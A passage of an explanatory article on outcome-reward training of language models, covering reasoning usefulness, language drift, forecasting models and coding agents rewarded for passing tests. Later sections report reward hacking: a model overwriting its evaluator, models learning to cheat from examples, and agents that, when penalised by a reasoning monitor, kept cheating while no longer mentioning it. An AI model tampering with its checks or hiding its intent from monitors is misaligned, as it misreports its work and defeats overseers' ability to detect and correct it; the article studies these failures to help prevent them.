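The importance of the reasoning fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. On 17 tasks, it became harder for another model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On one task that involved rotating and cropping grids of numbers, accuracy improved while the reasoning shrank to vague plans.

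They then trained separate models to answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning had become unimportant and uninformative, these models did about as well as the ones that reasoned, and were five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, reasoning gave an advantage of about 18 points. This is better evidence than the loan experiment that some reasoning text is useless, because training gave the models a chance to adapt to answering without it.

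Reasoning can still help on a task where a model's own reasoning has become useless. On eight tasks where the reasoning text had become unimportant, Yu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate worked explanations from a stronger model, without the final answers. After reward training, the text's importance was about 0.4 with 64 explanations and 0.05 with none. Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without explanations and reached between 50% and 63% with larger sets. The original model had converged on a poor strategy, as the agents in Invest did when they neglected the red banker.

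Adding a reward for importance, or for reasoning that another model could follow, also improved the text without lowering accuracy. These rewards didn't reliably help on tasks the model could hardly solve to begin with.

### Tasks that need the written steps

Removing the reasoning lowers accuracy much more on harder problems. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) replaced the finished reasoning of four models with filler text and then made the models answer. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 points on MATH-500, and the largest model lost 82 points on AIME 2024.

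They attribute this to the structure of the transformer, the type of network behind these models. A transformer performs a fixed number of layers of computation for each token, so it can't fit a long series of steps, each depending on the one before, into a single pass. It has to write down intermediate results and read them back.

He and colleagues also trained small transformers on a task of this kind, which required combining a sequence of 32 symbols in order. The models first learned to write the running result after each symbol, and then trained with rewards for the final answer only. They clearly needed the written steps, since they were right 71% to 80% of the time with them and less than 2% of the time without them, which is about the same as guessing among the 60 possible answers.

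Shuffling the sentences of finished reasoning changed the larger models' accuracy by at most 4.5 points, while shuffling individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing all the reasoning. The pattern was the same in 19 versions of Qwen3 models trained with correct or random rewards. However, a finished solution usually states the answer somewhere, so the model only has to find that sentence. The order of the steps may still have mattered when the model was working them out.

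Long reasoning can be necessary and still contain a lot of useless text. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes a study from Northeastern University and the University of California, Berkeley, in which 30% to 60% of the reasoning steps had minimal effect on models' answers to math questions. Goodfire's *Reasoning Theater* used probes to estimate from a model's internal state when its final answer was already determined. Models often kept writing after this point, depending on how hard the task was. Stopping early reduced token use by up to 68% with little loss of accuracy.

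### Reasoning that people can't read

Some outcome-trained models write reasoning that is hard for people to follow. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) quotes a stranger passage from an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, in which the fragment "Ear illusions" appears between remarks about code. The paper also cites two other studies that found illegible reasoning in leading models.

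Sullivan and Koller report that when a 2025 study by Jose removed the illegible parts of models' reasoning, performance dropped considerably. This suggests that the models were using those parts. If the odd phrases were superstitions, meaning that they merely happened to accompany successful attempts, removing them should have done no harm.

But a model may also do badly because the edited text is unlike anything it has written before. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda gave models filler text unrelated to the problem. In one test, lists of words such as animal or fruit names cut accuracy from 90.6% to almost zero. The model had stopped giving short answers as instructed, and with animal names it often wrote until the server timed out. A useful control for Jose's experiment would remove the same amount of readable text. A better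 one would train the model for a while without the odd phrases.

Researchers have proposed several reasons for the strange language. One is compression, since shorter text costs less to generate and developers often penalise length. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026), a length penalty during GRPO made models choose the shorter of two grammatical forms, for example by leaving out "that". Without a term to keep them close to their original versions, the models chose the shorter form over 98% of the time and still succeeded at the task. *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization* (2026) describes models that wrote fragments such as "cosine even, sine odd" when training favoured short answers. They largely returned to ordinary language when training rewarded accuracy again.

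When training penalizes length, leaving words out raises the measured reward, so this clipped style isn't superstition. But compression doesn't explain well why models use phrases that add length without any obvious meaning.

Another explanation is drift. If the reward depends only on the answer, a model's language can change in any way that doesn't affect the answers. Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome rewards set no upper limit on this change, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of texts does set one. They then trained each of three small models on GSM8K five times with each method. To measure legibility, they had other models guess the answer from part of the reasoning, without seeing the question.

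| Model | Accuracy before outcome training | Accuracy after | Legibility to other models | Legibility to other runs of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

The legibility scores compare outcome training with imitation, and a negative score means the reasoning was harder to follow after outcome training. For accuracy before training, a response counts as correct if either its first or last answer is correct, because the untrained models often went on to invent more questions.

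Llama's and Gemma's reasoning became harder to follow, even for other runs that had started from the same model. Each run developed its own habits, as Skinner's pigeons did. Qwen could already solve most of the problems and mainly needed to learn to stop after answering, and its reasoning stayed about as legible as it was after imitation training. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model has to discover new behaviour. This is plausible, but Qwen was the only one of the three models that already knew the task, and it may have differed for other reasons. None of the three wrote anything as strange as the GPT-5 passage.

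Text that has drifted can still be useful. A phrase can acquire a new meaning by accident and then become part of how the model solves problems, so removing it would hurt performance. How text reads can also be a poor guide to whether it works. Quanta Magazine reports that Subbarao Kambhampati's research group at Arizona State University replaced correct reasoning with incorrect or irrelevant text without lowering performance on a formal reasoning task.

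Sullivan and Koller also argue that preventing drift must limit performance, but their proof doesn't show that readable reasoning is less accurate. They define drift as any departure from the way people would write both the reasoning and the answer. Because people make mistakes, a model that always answered correctly would have drifted infinitely far under this definition, even if it wrote perfect English. Sullivan and Koller accept that the proof allows all the drift to be in the answers rather than the reasoning. They respond that if a model followed human reasoning to the right answer on a problem people usually get wrong, it would have to be using the words with a new meaning. However, the model could instead have found a correct solution in plain language that people rarely think of.

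DeepSeek rewarded its model for keeping to one language, which changed the habit through training instead of deleting text afterwards. This comes closer to testing whether the habit helps the model. Performance dropped only slightly, which suggests that most of the language mixing was unnecessary. A similar experiment is needed to tell whether passages like GPT-5's are superstition or a useful private language.

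## Language models trained to forecast world events

Castellan's students learned to predict arrows from cues that were right about 80% of the time. The closest equivalent for a language model is forecasting. The model reads the news, gives a probability that an event will happen, and receives a reward once the result is known. The results are noisy, because a careless forecaster can outscore a careful one by luck, and they often arrive weeks or months after the forecast. But if the reward measures the accuracy of the probabilities, and the model can't find out the result in advance, it can raise its average reward only by forecasting better.

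### A score that favours honest probabilities

Most of these projects use the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950:

Brier score = (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, so the reward is the score with its sign reversed. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows four forecasts of an event whose true probability is 70%.

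| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it doesn't | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 100% | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Suppose a forecast p is scored by its squared error, (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If the event's true probability is q, the average score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term is due to chance, and no forecaster can reduce it. The second is zero only when p equals q, so forecasting the true probability gives the lowest, and therefore best, average score. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. Some reasonable-looking rules lack it, such as scoring by the absolute error, |p − y|. If an event had a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would then average 0.42 and a forecast of 100% would average 0.30, so training would favour false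 certainty.

A proper scoring rule favours the right probability only on average. Levy (2025) points out in the Oxford thesis *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* that a single result can penalise a correct probability, and that a correct probability short of certainty never earns the maximum reward. In the table, 80% beats 70% whenever the event happens, which is seven times out of ten. It does worse on average only because it loses more reward when the event doesn't happen. The average difference is just 0.01, so the 70% forecast's expected lead reaches twice the typical effect of luck only after about 340 such events. More attempts by the model at the same question don't reduce the effect of luck, because they all share one result.

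### Training on ten thousand market questions

Polymarket is a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 60 cents means traders collectively put the chance at about 60%. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 Polymarket questions. The model had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. For each question, they picked a random date while the market was open and gave the model news headlines from before that date. In a second experiment, they added about 100,000 automatically generated questions.

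The test set had 1,265 questions, all with forecast dates after the last training question had resolved. Calibration error measures how far stated probabilities are from actual frequencies. It is zero if events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and the same holds for every other stated probability.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
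| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Trained with GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| Trained with ReMax, average of seven forecasts | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

ReMax, a related method, subtracts a baseline from the reward and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The best of the trained models beat o1, a much larger model, but was far behind the market. Its lead depended on the extra questions and on averaging seven forecasts. The ReMax model trained on 10,000 questions scored 0.199, almost the same as o1.

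Turtel and colleagues also simulated a one-share bet on every question. They bet on the event if the model's probability was above the market price and against it if it was below, adding a cent for costs. The ReMax model made $52 on bets costing $433, compared with $39 for o1. Nearly all of its profit came from questions priced between 40 and 60 cents, where its bets won 11.8 percentage points more often than the prices implied. A forecaster can be less accurate than the market overall and still have information that prices don't reflect. But the untrained model also made a profit, so part of the gain may have come from outdated prices in quiet markets or from news that revealed the results.

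With standard GRPO and no safeguards, 39.3% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and many were exactly 0% or 100%. One question asked whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times during a press event with Emmanuel Macron. The model reasoned that this was improbable and forecast a probability of 0.000.

Removing the division by the standard deviation cut the share of extreme forecasts to 7.9%, but some answers then switched between English and Chinese or broke off mid-sentence. When Turtel and colleagues trained for longer on the larger set, they added penalties for gibberish, stray foreign text and missing explanations. These problems became less common, and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

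### Why GRPO makes forecasts too confident

Suppose a model forecasts 65% in half of its attempts at the 70% event and 75% in the other half. Both forecasts are off by five points, so training should favour neither. The table shows the advantage of the 75% forecast with and without GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

| | If the event happens (70% of the time) | If it doesn't (30%) | Average |
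|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracting the mean only | +0.03 | −0.07 | 0 |
| Also dividing by the standard deviation | +1 | −1 | +0.4 |

Under the Brier score, the bolder forecast loses more when it is wrong than it gains when it is right. The division removes this difference, so training favours whichever forecast scores better more often.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ALPHABET*, derive a general formula for the effect. For an event with two possible outcomes, GRPO pushes the model towards this forecast instead of the true chance q:

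preferred forecast = (q / σ₁) / (q / σ₁ + (1 − q) / σ₀)

Here σ₁ is the standard deviation of the attempts' rewards if the event happens, and σ₀ is the standard deviation if it doesn't. When forecasts cluster near 70%, a small change in the forecast changes the Brier reward in proportion to 0.6 if the event happens and 1.4 if it doesn't. The preferred forecast is therefore (0.7 / 0.6) / (0.7 / 0.6 + 0.3 / 1.4), or about 84%.

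If the forecasts moved to 84%, the same calculation would push them to about 93%, and then higher still. For tightly clustered forecasts, the preferred odds are the true odds multiplied by the model's current odds. When the true probability and the forecast are both 70%, this is 7:3 times 7:3, or 49:9 (about 84%). Forecasts near 50% have odds of about 1:1, so the division does no harm until the model begins to lean one way.

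The formula assumes a large group of attempts based on the same evidence and leaves out a small constant that GRPO adds to avoid dividing by zero. With more than two outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious or shift probability between outcomes.

Bereket and Leskovec (2025) had already shown the runaway effect for yes-or-no outcomes in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*. They simulated 20 categories of question, each with its own hidden rate of "yes" answers, and a simple model that picked a probability from 1% to 99% for each category. They used a logarithmic score, which is also strictly proper. After training with GRPO, the model predicted 99% for every category with a rate above one half and 1% for every category with a rate below it.

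They then trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on real biological experiments to predict whether reducing one gene's activity would strongly affect a pattern of activity in other genes. They compared GRPO with PPO, which uses a critic, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others.

| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
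|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 68% |
| RLOO | 0.002 | 0.040 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 67% |

Accuracy doesn't reveal the problem, because forecasts of 70% and 99% both count as "yes". Clipping made almost no difference in the simulation, so it wasn't the cause. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern with world events. Dividing by the standard deviation made the probabilities worse under both the Brier and logarithmic scores, while accuracy in picking the most likely outcome stayed about the same.

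This overconfidence comes from how GRPO turns rewards into updates. It isn't proxy exploitation, because it lowers the measured reward as well as the quality of the forecasts. In the gene experiments, GRPO's reward on questions kept out of training began to fall early. A developer could therefore choose a good reward and still train a badly calibrated forecaster.

### Finding evidence and judging it

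Turtel and colleagues' model couldn't look anything up, so training couldn't improve its research. Ye and colleagues trained an agent that could search a news archive, read articles and run calculations. They started from GLM-4.5-Air, a 106-billion-parameter model, and used GRPO without the division. The training set had 1,028 Polymarket events. The agent forecast most of them on several dates before the result, which made 3,965 tasks. On each date, the agent could see only articles published by then, and the researchers scored every forecast against the final result.

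The agent was tested on events from March to May 2026, after the training period. Forecast-Dojo uses more Polymarket events, while FutureX draws on many other websites. These Brier scores sum the squared errors over all possible answers and can reach 2, so they aren't comparable with the scores above.

| | Forecast-Dojo accuracy | Forecast-Dojo Brier score | FutureX accuracy | FutureX Brier score |
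|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 41.6% | 0.731 | 51.3% | 0.612 |
| Trained on one date per event | 47.2% | 0.668 | 53.2% | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates | 50.5% | 0.626 | 57.9% | 0.528 |
| Several dates, with notes carried forward | 49.3% | 0.630 | 55.2% | 0.545 |

Training on several dates helped most with early forecasts. Compared with training on one date, it improved the Forecast-Dojo score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks ahead, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days. Letting the agent keep notes between dates didn't improve the score further. Ye and colleagues suggest that this was a credit assignment problem, since training rewarded each date separately, so a note got no credit for helping a later forecast.

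A forecast can be poor because the agent missed evidence or because it misjudged what it found. Suppose the articles it found justify a 70% forecast, but the agent reports 90%. The rest of the news would raise the justified forecast to 80% half the time and lower it to 60% the other half. On average, missing the rest of the news adds 0.1², or 0.01, to the ordinary Brier score, and misjudging the articles adds 0.2², or 0.04. Ye and colleagues prove that the two losses always add up in this way on average, provided that no information about the result has leaked.

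To separate the agent's skill at finding articles from its skill at forecasting, the researchers saved the articles it found before training and those it found after. They then had both versions of the agent forecast from each set without searching.

| Version making the forecast | No articles | Articles found before training | Articles found after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
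| After training | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

Better articles improved the score by about 0.015, and better use of the same articles improved it by about 0.06. Two outside models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also forecast slightly better with the trained agent's articles. This suggests that the articles were more informative in general, not just for the agent that found them.

The column without articles shows that part of the improvement came from more cautious predictions. Giving every answer the same probability scores 0.771 on this benchmark. Without articles, the untrained model scored worse than that, and the trained model scored about the same.

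Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, also trained a model to search, using 2,113 Polymarket questions. Its calibration error fell from 0.185 to 0.128, and the share of questions it answered rose from 79% to nearly all. Its searches per attempt fell from 3.8 to 2.25. On 265 later questions it scored 0.254, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 at 0.256.

That ranking is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering 50% would have scored 0.25. Although the researchers chose questions on which the market was undecided, the market's prices still scored about 0.19. The model clearly learned to avoid some overconfident forecasts, but the results are much weaker evidence that it learned to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The researchers used standard GRPO and didn't report results for a version that omits the division, so the effect of the update rule on these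 results is unclear.

### Market prices as a faster reward

A trainer who doesn't want to wait for results can reward the model for matching the current market price. Levy trained small Qwen models this way on the 512 Polymarket questions with the most trading. The smallest model's score for disagreement with the market fell from 1.66 to 0.42, compared with 0.62 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. This shows that the model learned to predict prices, but not that it predicted events better than Claude, because Levy used the same prices for the training reward and the test.

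Levy also tried to measure how much worse models learn from outcomes than from the underlying probabilities. He took school math problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage probability. He rewarded one model for getting close to the answer itself and another for getting close to a random result, which was 100 with that probability and 0 otherwise. After 512 problems, the first model solved about 75% and the second about 65%, slightly below the 67.5% of a model rewarded only for using the right format.

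On real questions with known results, Levy's models learned to answer 50% every time. He attributed this to noise in the outcomes. But random errors in rewards usually slow learning rather than prevent it, and Turtel and colleagues succeeded with far more questions. In a note added in October 2026, Levy wrote that he had not known about the problem with GRPO's division, and that this weakens his results on outcome training.

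Lee, Yang and colleagues argue in *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that whether outcomes or market prices make the better reward depends on how many similar events there are. Suppose the market consistently gives 75% to a type of event that happens 70% of the time. A single outcome, 0% or 100%, is typically about 46 points from the true chance, so the market price is a much better guide. But the error in an average of outcomes shrinks as events accumulate, and after about 84 events it is typically smaller than the market's five-point error. Daily price movements are frequent enough for this averaging to work, but presidential elections are too rare.

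Rewarding a model only for matching market prices does not train it to correct the market's mistakes. Lee and colleagues describe a compromise from earlier work by Danny Halawi and colleagues, who accepted any forecast up to 15 percentage points from the market price in the direction of the actual result. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct.

When Afifi and colleagues showed models the market price, every model they tested moved close to the market's forecast and none reliably beat it. Hiding the price made the commercial models' Brier scores worse by 0.055 to 0.075. Copying a good market is sensible, but it doesn't help with the many questions that have no market, so the team hid prices during training and in their main test.

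### When the result leaks

Most of these projects train on past events, so the outcome is available immediately, but the model has to forecast as if the event had not yet happened. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways the outcome can leak. The model may have learned it in its original training, or the material supplied for the forecast may contain it.

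If reports of an event's result leak into the material a model can search, the model can look up the answer instead of forecasting it. For an event with a 70% chance, the best forecast made without knowing the result has an average Brier score of 0.21, while a model that finds the result can get a perfect score of zero. Training would then reinforce searching for such reports. This would be proxy exploitation, because the habit raises the training reward but is useless for forecasting events that haven't happened yet.

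Developers can avoid the first kind of leak by using events that happened after the model's release. Ye and colleagues used a version of GLM-4.5-Air released in July 2025, and their first forecast date was in August. But this leaves only a few months of events. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained during an economic boom may forecast badly in a recession. In Hogarth's terms, a training set limited to one unusual period can be wicked even if nothing leaks.

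The second kind of leakage is harder to prevent, because a page with an old date may contain newer information. *TEMPO* (2026) tested models on ranking stocks. When the researchers only told one model to ignore later information, its leakage rate was 5.4%, but when they gave it search with a date filter, the rate rose to 9.8%. The search returned financial news closely related to the answer, some of which described later events. To prevent such leaks, Afifi and colleagues blocked prediction-market websites, filtered pages by date and had another language model check each remaining result. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a stricter approach, which freezes a collection of articles on the forecast date, excludes those with unclear dates, and has a separate model determine the result from later news.

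Even the choice of questions can leak results. Among questions that ask whether an event will happen by December, those resolved by June have probably resolved "yes", because a question usually can't resolve "no" until its deadline. A model could learn to answer "yes" to such questions without knowing anything about the events. Turtel and colleagues avoided this in their test by using only questions whose original closing date had passed.

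They also showed the model each training question only once. They found that on a second pass the model in effect "learns the future" by memorising what happened. Lee and colleagues suggest watching for forecasts close to 0% or 100% as a sign that a model isn't searching and reasoning properly. GRPO's division can also produce such forecasts without any leak, so a developer would need to rule out that cause first.

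Testing on later events is the best check on all of this. It is strongest when the questions are still open, because the results don't exist yet and so can't leak. Comparing scores on events before and after a model's training cutoff is less conclusive. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) points out that a model's legitimate knowledge also varies with how far an event is from the cutoff, so leakage doesn't account for all of the difference in scores. Ye and colleagues' gains on later events from different websites are good evidence of competence, although the test used events that had already happened and covered only three months.

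### Whether good forecasts come from good reasoning

A model can improve its forecasts in ways its written reasoning doesn't show. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied two outcome-trained forecasters that give an answer and then their confidence. When the researchers forced the larger model, with 32 billion parameters, to answer immediately, it gave its usual answer on 67% of questions. Its confidence was almost unchanged, and reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points.

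The researchers tested the smaller model by removing one news article at a time from its prompt. This changed the model's confidence by more than five points in 460 cases. In 107 of these (23%), the reasoning changed no more than it normally would between attempts. The reasoning reflected the influence of false evidence much more reliably. When the researchers inserted a misleading article, the model followed and cited it on 81% of questions, and followed it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

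So the reasoning is an unreliable account of what influenced the forecast, though it isn't pure rationalisation. We can't tell whether the outcome rewards caused this, because the tests didn't compare the models with their versions from before forecasting training. The same model was also overconfident. When it stated about 93% confidence, it was right 70% of the time.

Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, looked for reasoning errors, such as overstated evidence or unsupported changes in probability, in 150 attempts by advanced agents at 30 live Polymarket questions. Attempts with errors predicted the right result about as often as attempts without them. Chai and colleagues conclude that outcomes can't reveal bad reasoning. This conclusion is too strong, because 30 results are too few to detect a moderate difference,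 and a correct yes-or-no prediction can still come with a poor probability. If an error made no difference over thousands of events, it would matter only to people who rely on the explanation.

One forecasting agent is trained on process feedback instead of outcomes. It researches a question in stages and summarises what it knows after each one. Another language model, which never sees how the event turns out, scores each stage for its searches, use of evidence, logic, probabilities and record-keeping. Each stage receives a score between 0 and 1, or −1 for a serious fault such as inventing facts. This reward is available immediately, even for events that are years away.

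The table shows Brier scores on live questions for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. The first test had 229 questions and the second had 126.

| | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| After learning to imitate research in stages | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| After process rewards with GRPO | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| After process rewards with PPO | 0.151 | 0.147 |
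| Market prices | – | 0.134 |

Training on the process rewards with PPO produced most of the improvement on ForecastBench, but on Polymarket most of the improvement came before that stage. The comparison doesn't include the same model trained on outcome rewards, so it can't show which kind of reward works better. As with other rewards given by a language model judge, the agent could also learn to raise its scores from the judge without forecasting better, and only checking its forecasts against real events would reveal this.

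## Coding agents rewarded for passing tests

A coding agent can attempt the same repair a hundred times, each in a fresh copy of the project, and a test program can score each attempt soon after it ends. A forecasting agent gets only one result for each event, however many forecasts it makes, and the developer has to wait for the event to happen. A coding attempt may still involve thousands of actions, but because attempts can be repeated and scored quickly, software is the main field for training language models with outcome rewards on long tasks.

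Open-source projects also supply ready-made tasks. Their public records include bug reports, the changes that fixed the bugs, and tests that fail before the fix and pass after it. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, contains 500 such problems from 12 projects. The agent gets the project as it was before the fix, and its change counts as correct if the tests pass. Developers can build training tasks the same way.

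Tests check a program on particular inputs, but developers want a repair that also works on other inputs, leaves the rest of the project intact and makes sense to the people who will maintain it. The tests often run on the same computer as the agent, so the agent may be able to alter them or the program that reports their results.

### Wrong programs that pass

Several studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey measured how often tests accept incorrect programs. HumanEval and MBPP are two older sets of short programming exercises. When researchers gave HumanEval about 80 times as many tests, models' success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. MBPP's original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that a larger set of tests rejected. Inspection showed that only about half of the programs on which the two sets disagreed were wrong, so the larger set also gave some incorrect results.

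Another study tested the worst case by having an automated attacker try to write changes that were known to be incorrect but would pass the tests. It succeeded on 18.4% of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks in a single attempt, and on 28.5% when it could keep trying. On R2E-Gym, a collection of coding tasks for agents, it succeeded on at least 25%. These figures measure how many tasks have exploitable gaps in their tests, not how often an agent trying to fix the bug gets a wrong answer past them, which could be much rarer. But gaps that no honest programmer would stumble on can still matter, because reward training reinforces whatever passes.

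Even a low rate of false passes is a problem on hard tasks. Suppose the tests accept every correct program and 10% of incorrect ones.

| Programs that are right | Programs that pass | Passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 9% |
| 20% | 28% | 29% |
| 2% | 11.8% | 83% |

Random false passes would slow learning, but if most false passes come from the same trick, training on the hardest tasks mainly reinforces that trick.

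Adding tests to close gaps in a test suite can introduce a new error, because the added tests may reject correct code. In the attacker study, 61.9% of the tests that a language model wrote for this purpose were defective and rejected the project's own fix. A procedure that ran the new tests before accepting them did better, repairing 9 of 11 exploitable tasks for $3.60.

Some gaps in tests do not need repair. MBPP's tests raised the training reward without changing accuracy elsewhere, but the amount of incorrect code that passed did not grow over 800 training steps. The model had apparently not found a general way to get incorrect programs past the tests.

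### Whether maintainers would accept the work

A project's maintainers check code more strictly than the tests do. They read each proposed change, known as a pull request or PR, and decide whether to merge it into the main version of the code. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects judged 296 changes by five AI models, the newest from late 2025. All but 31 of the changes had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change.

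The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a rate of 34% became a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests. The models' scores from maintainer review were about 24 percentage points lower than their scores from the tests.

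Some of the rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke something else. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, so they lacked something useful that the tests never rewarded, like the readable code in the two-question test. Newer models did better on quality. Claude Opus 4 passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers rejected many of the additional passing changes for poor quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality.

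The finding that half would be rejected may make the models look worse than they are, because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises the change. METR also expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. But it asked maintainers to overlook missing tests, which favored the models. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. When it checked failed changes for 27 bugs, it found only one bug where a valid repair had failed the tests.

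OpenAI found many more such errors in its own audit. In February 2026 it announced that SWE-bench Verified was no longer useful, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the audited tests rejected correct solutions. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because OpenAI focused on problems that models often failed, where faulty tests are most likely to be found.

FrontierCode, a benchmark from the coding company Cognition, tries to include maintainers' judgement in its scores. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks for projects they maintain, and spent over 40 hours on each task. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, an agent's change has to pass tests that the agent can't see and meet criteria written by a maintainer, such as leaving existing behaviour intact and following the project's style.

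Cognition released version 2.0 of FrontierCode in October 2026. In a comparison that Anthropic published the next month, Claude Fable 5.2 scored highest, with 49.1%. This score isn't comparable to METR's "half", because METR's figure covers only changes that had already passed the tests. But test-gaming is a poor explanation for work of this standard on nearly half of a set of difficult tasks, so the score is good evidence of competence. It is weaker evidence about which training produced that competence, since developers combine outcome rewards with several other kinds of training. If developers began to reward models for meeting FrontierCode's criteria, those criteria would become another proxy that a model might learn to satisfy without satisfying the maintainer.

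### When training finds a way around the tests

The most damaging cases occur when the agent can change its own score. In one experiment described by Gupta and Joshi, Phi-4-mini, a small language model, could overwrite the program that evaluated its solutions to coding problems. Its early attempts to do so failed, and it tried less often. Later attempts succeeded, and training reinforced them until the model tampered with the evaluator in 99.9% of its attempts at the coding problems. It solved only 1.2% of the problems. Tampering rebounded most readily when honest solutions seldom earned a reward, as the table of false passes would suggest.

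The same researchers found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked shortcut-taking, and during training they reduced the advantage of attempts in which the pattern was strong. Tampering fell to 24.9% and the share of problems solved rose to 12.0%. Suppressing the pattern only after training, as the model wrote its answers, lowered tampering to 72.3%, which suggests that the habit is much harder to remove once training has reinforced it.

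Models can also learn to cheat from examples. Khalifa and colleagues first trained six models to imitate worked attempts at coding tasks, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began to cheat within 100 steps of reward training, and their real performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their real performance stopped improving. Rare trigger phrases were often harmless in the arithmetic experiments, but 1.2% may be enough here because altering the marks earns reward far more reliably than a badly solved problem does. Removing the examples that had passed by cheating prevented the effect.

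Developers can often close the gap once they know about it. One study of agents that use software tools found that better-protected graders cut successful exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without reducing the number of tasks completed. Finding the gap is harder. When language models reviewed coding attempts for signs of cheating, comparing ten attempts at once helped considerably, but they still missed most of the subtler cases, where the code looked like an ordinary solution.

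### Penalties for what models write

Another way to catch an agent cheating is to read its reasoning. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training on coding tasks, an advanced reasoning model found two ways to cheat that worked on every task in the set. Its reasoning often included an explicit plan to use them. GPT-4o, a weaker model, caught 95% of these attempts when given both the reasoning and the actions, but 60% when given only the actions.

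A monitor this good at catching cheating could also be used in training, by subtracting reward whenever it flags the agent. Baker and colleagues tried this. A little of this training made the agent cheat less and solve somewhat more tasks properly. After more of it, the agent still cheated at a significant rate but no longer wrote about it, so the monitor stopped detecting the cheating.

To see why both happen, suppose an honest attempt passes 30% of the time, a shortcut always passes, and the penalty cancels the reward whenever the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning.

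| Behaviour | Average reward, no penalty | Average reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | 1 | 1 |

Without the penalty, the agent gets the same reward whether or not it mentions the shortcut. With the penalty, honest work earns more than a shortcut the agent mentions, which explains the early improvement. But a shortcut it doesn't mention earns more than either. If the agent ever takes the shortcut without mentioning it, training will reinforce that behavior and make it more common with each further step.

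Google produced the same effect by accident, in a small run that wasn't part of any production model. A penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly covered the model's written reasoning as well as its work. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the case as an example of why the company doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The details are in a passage of Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

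| Over the course of the run | Change |
|---|---|
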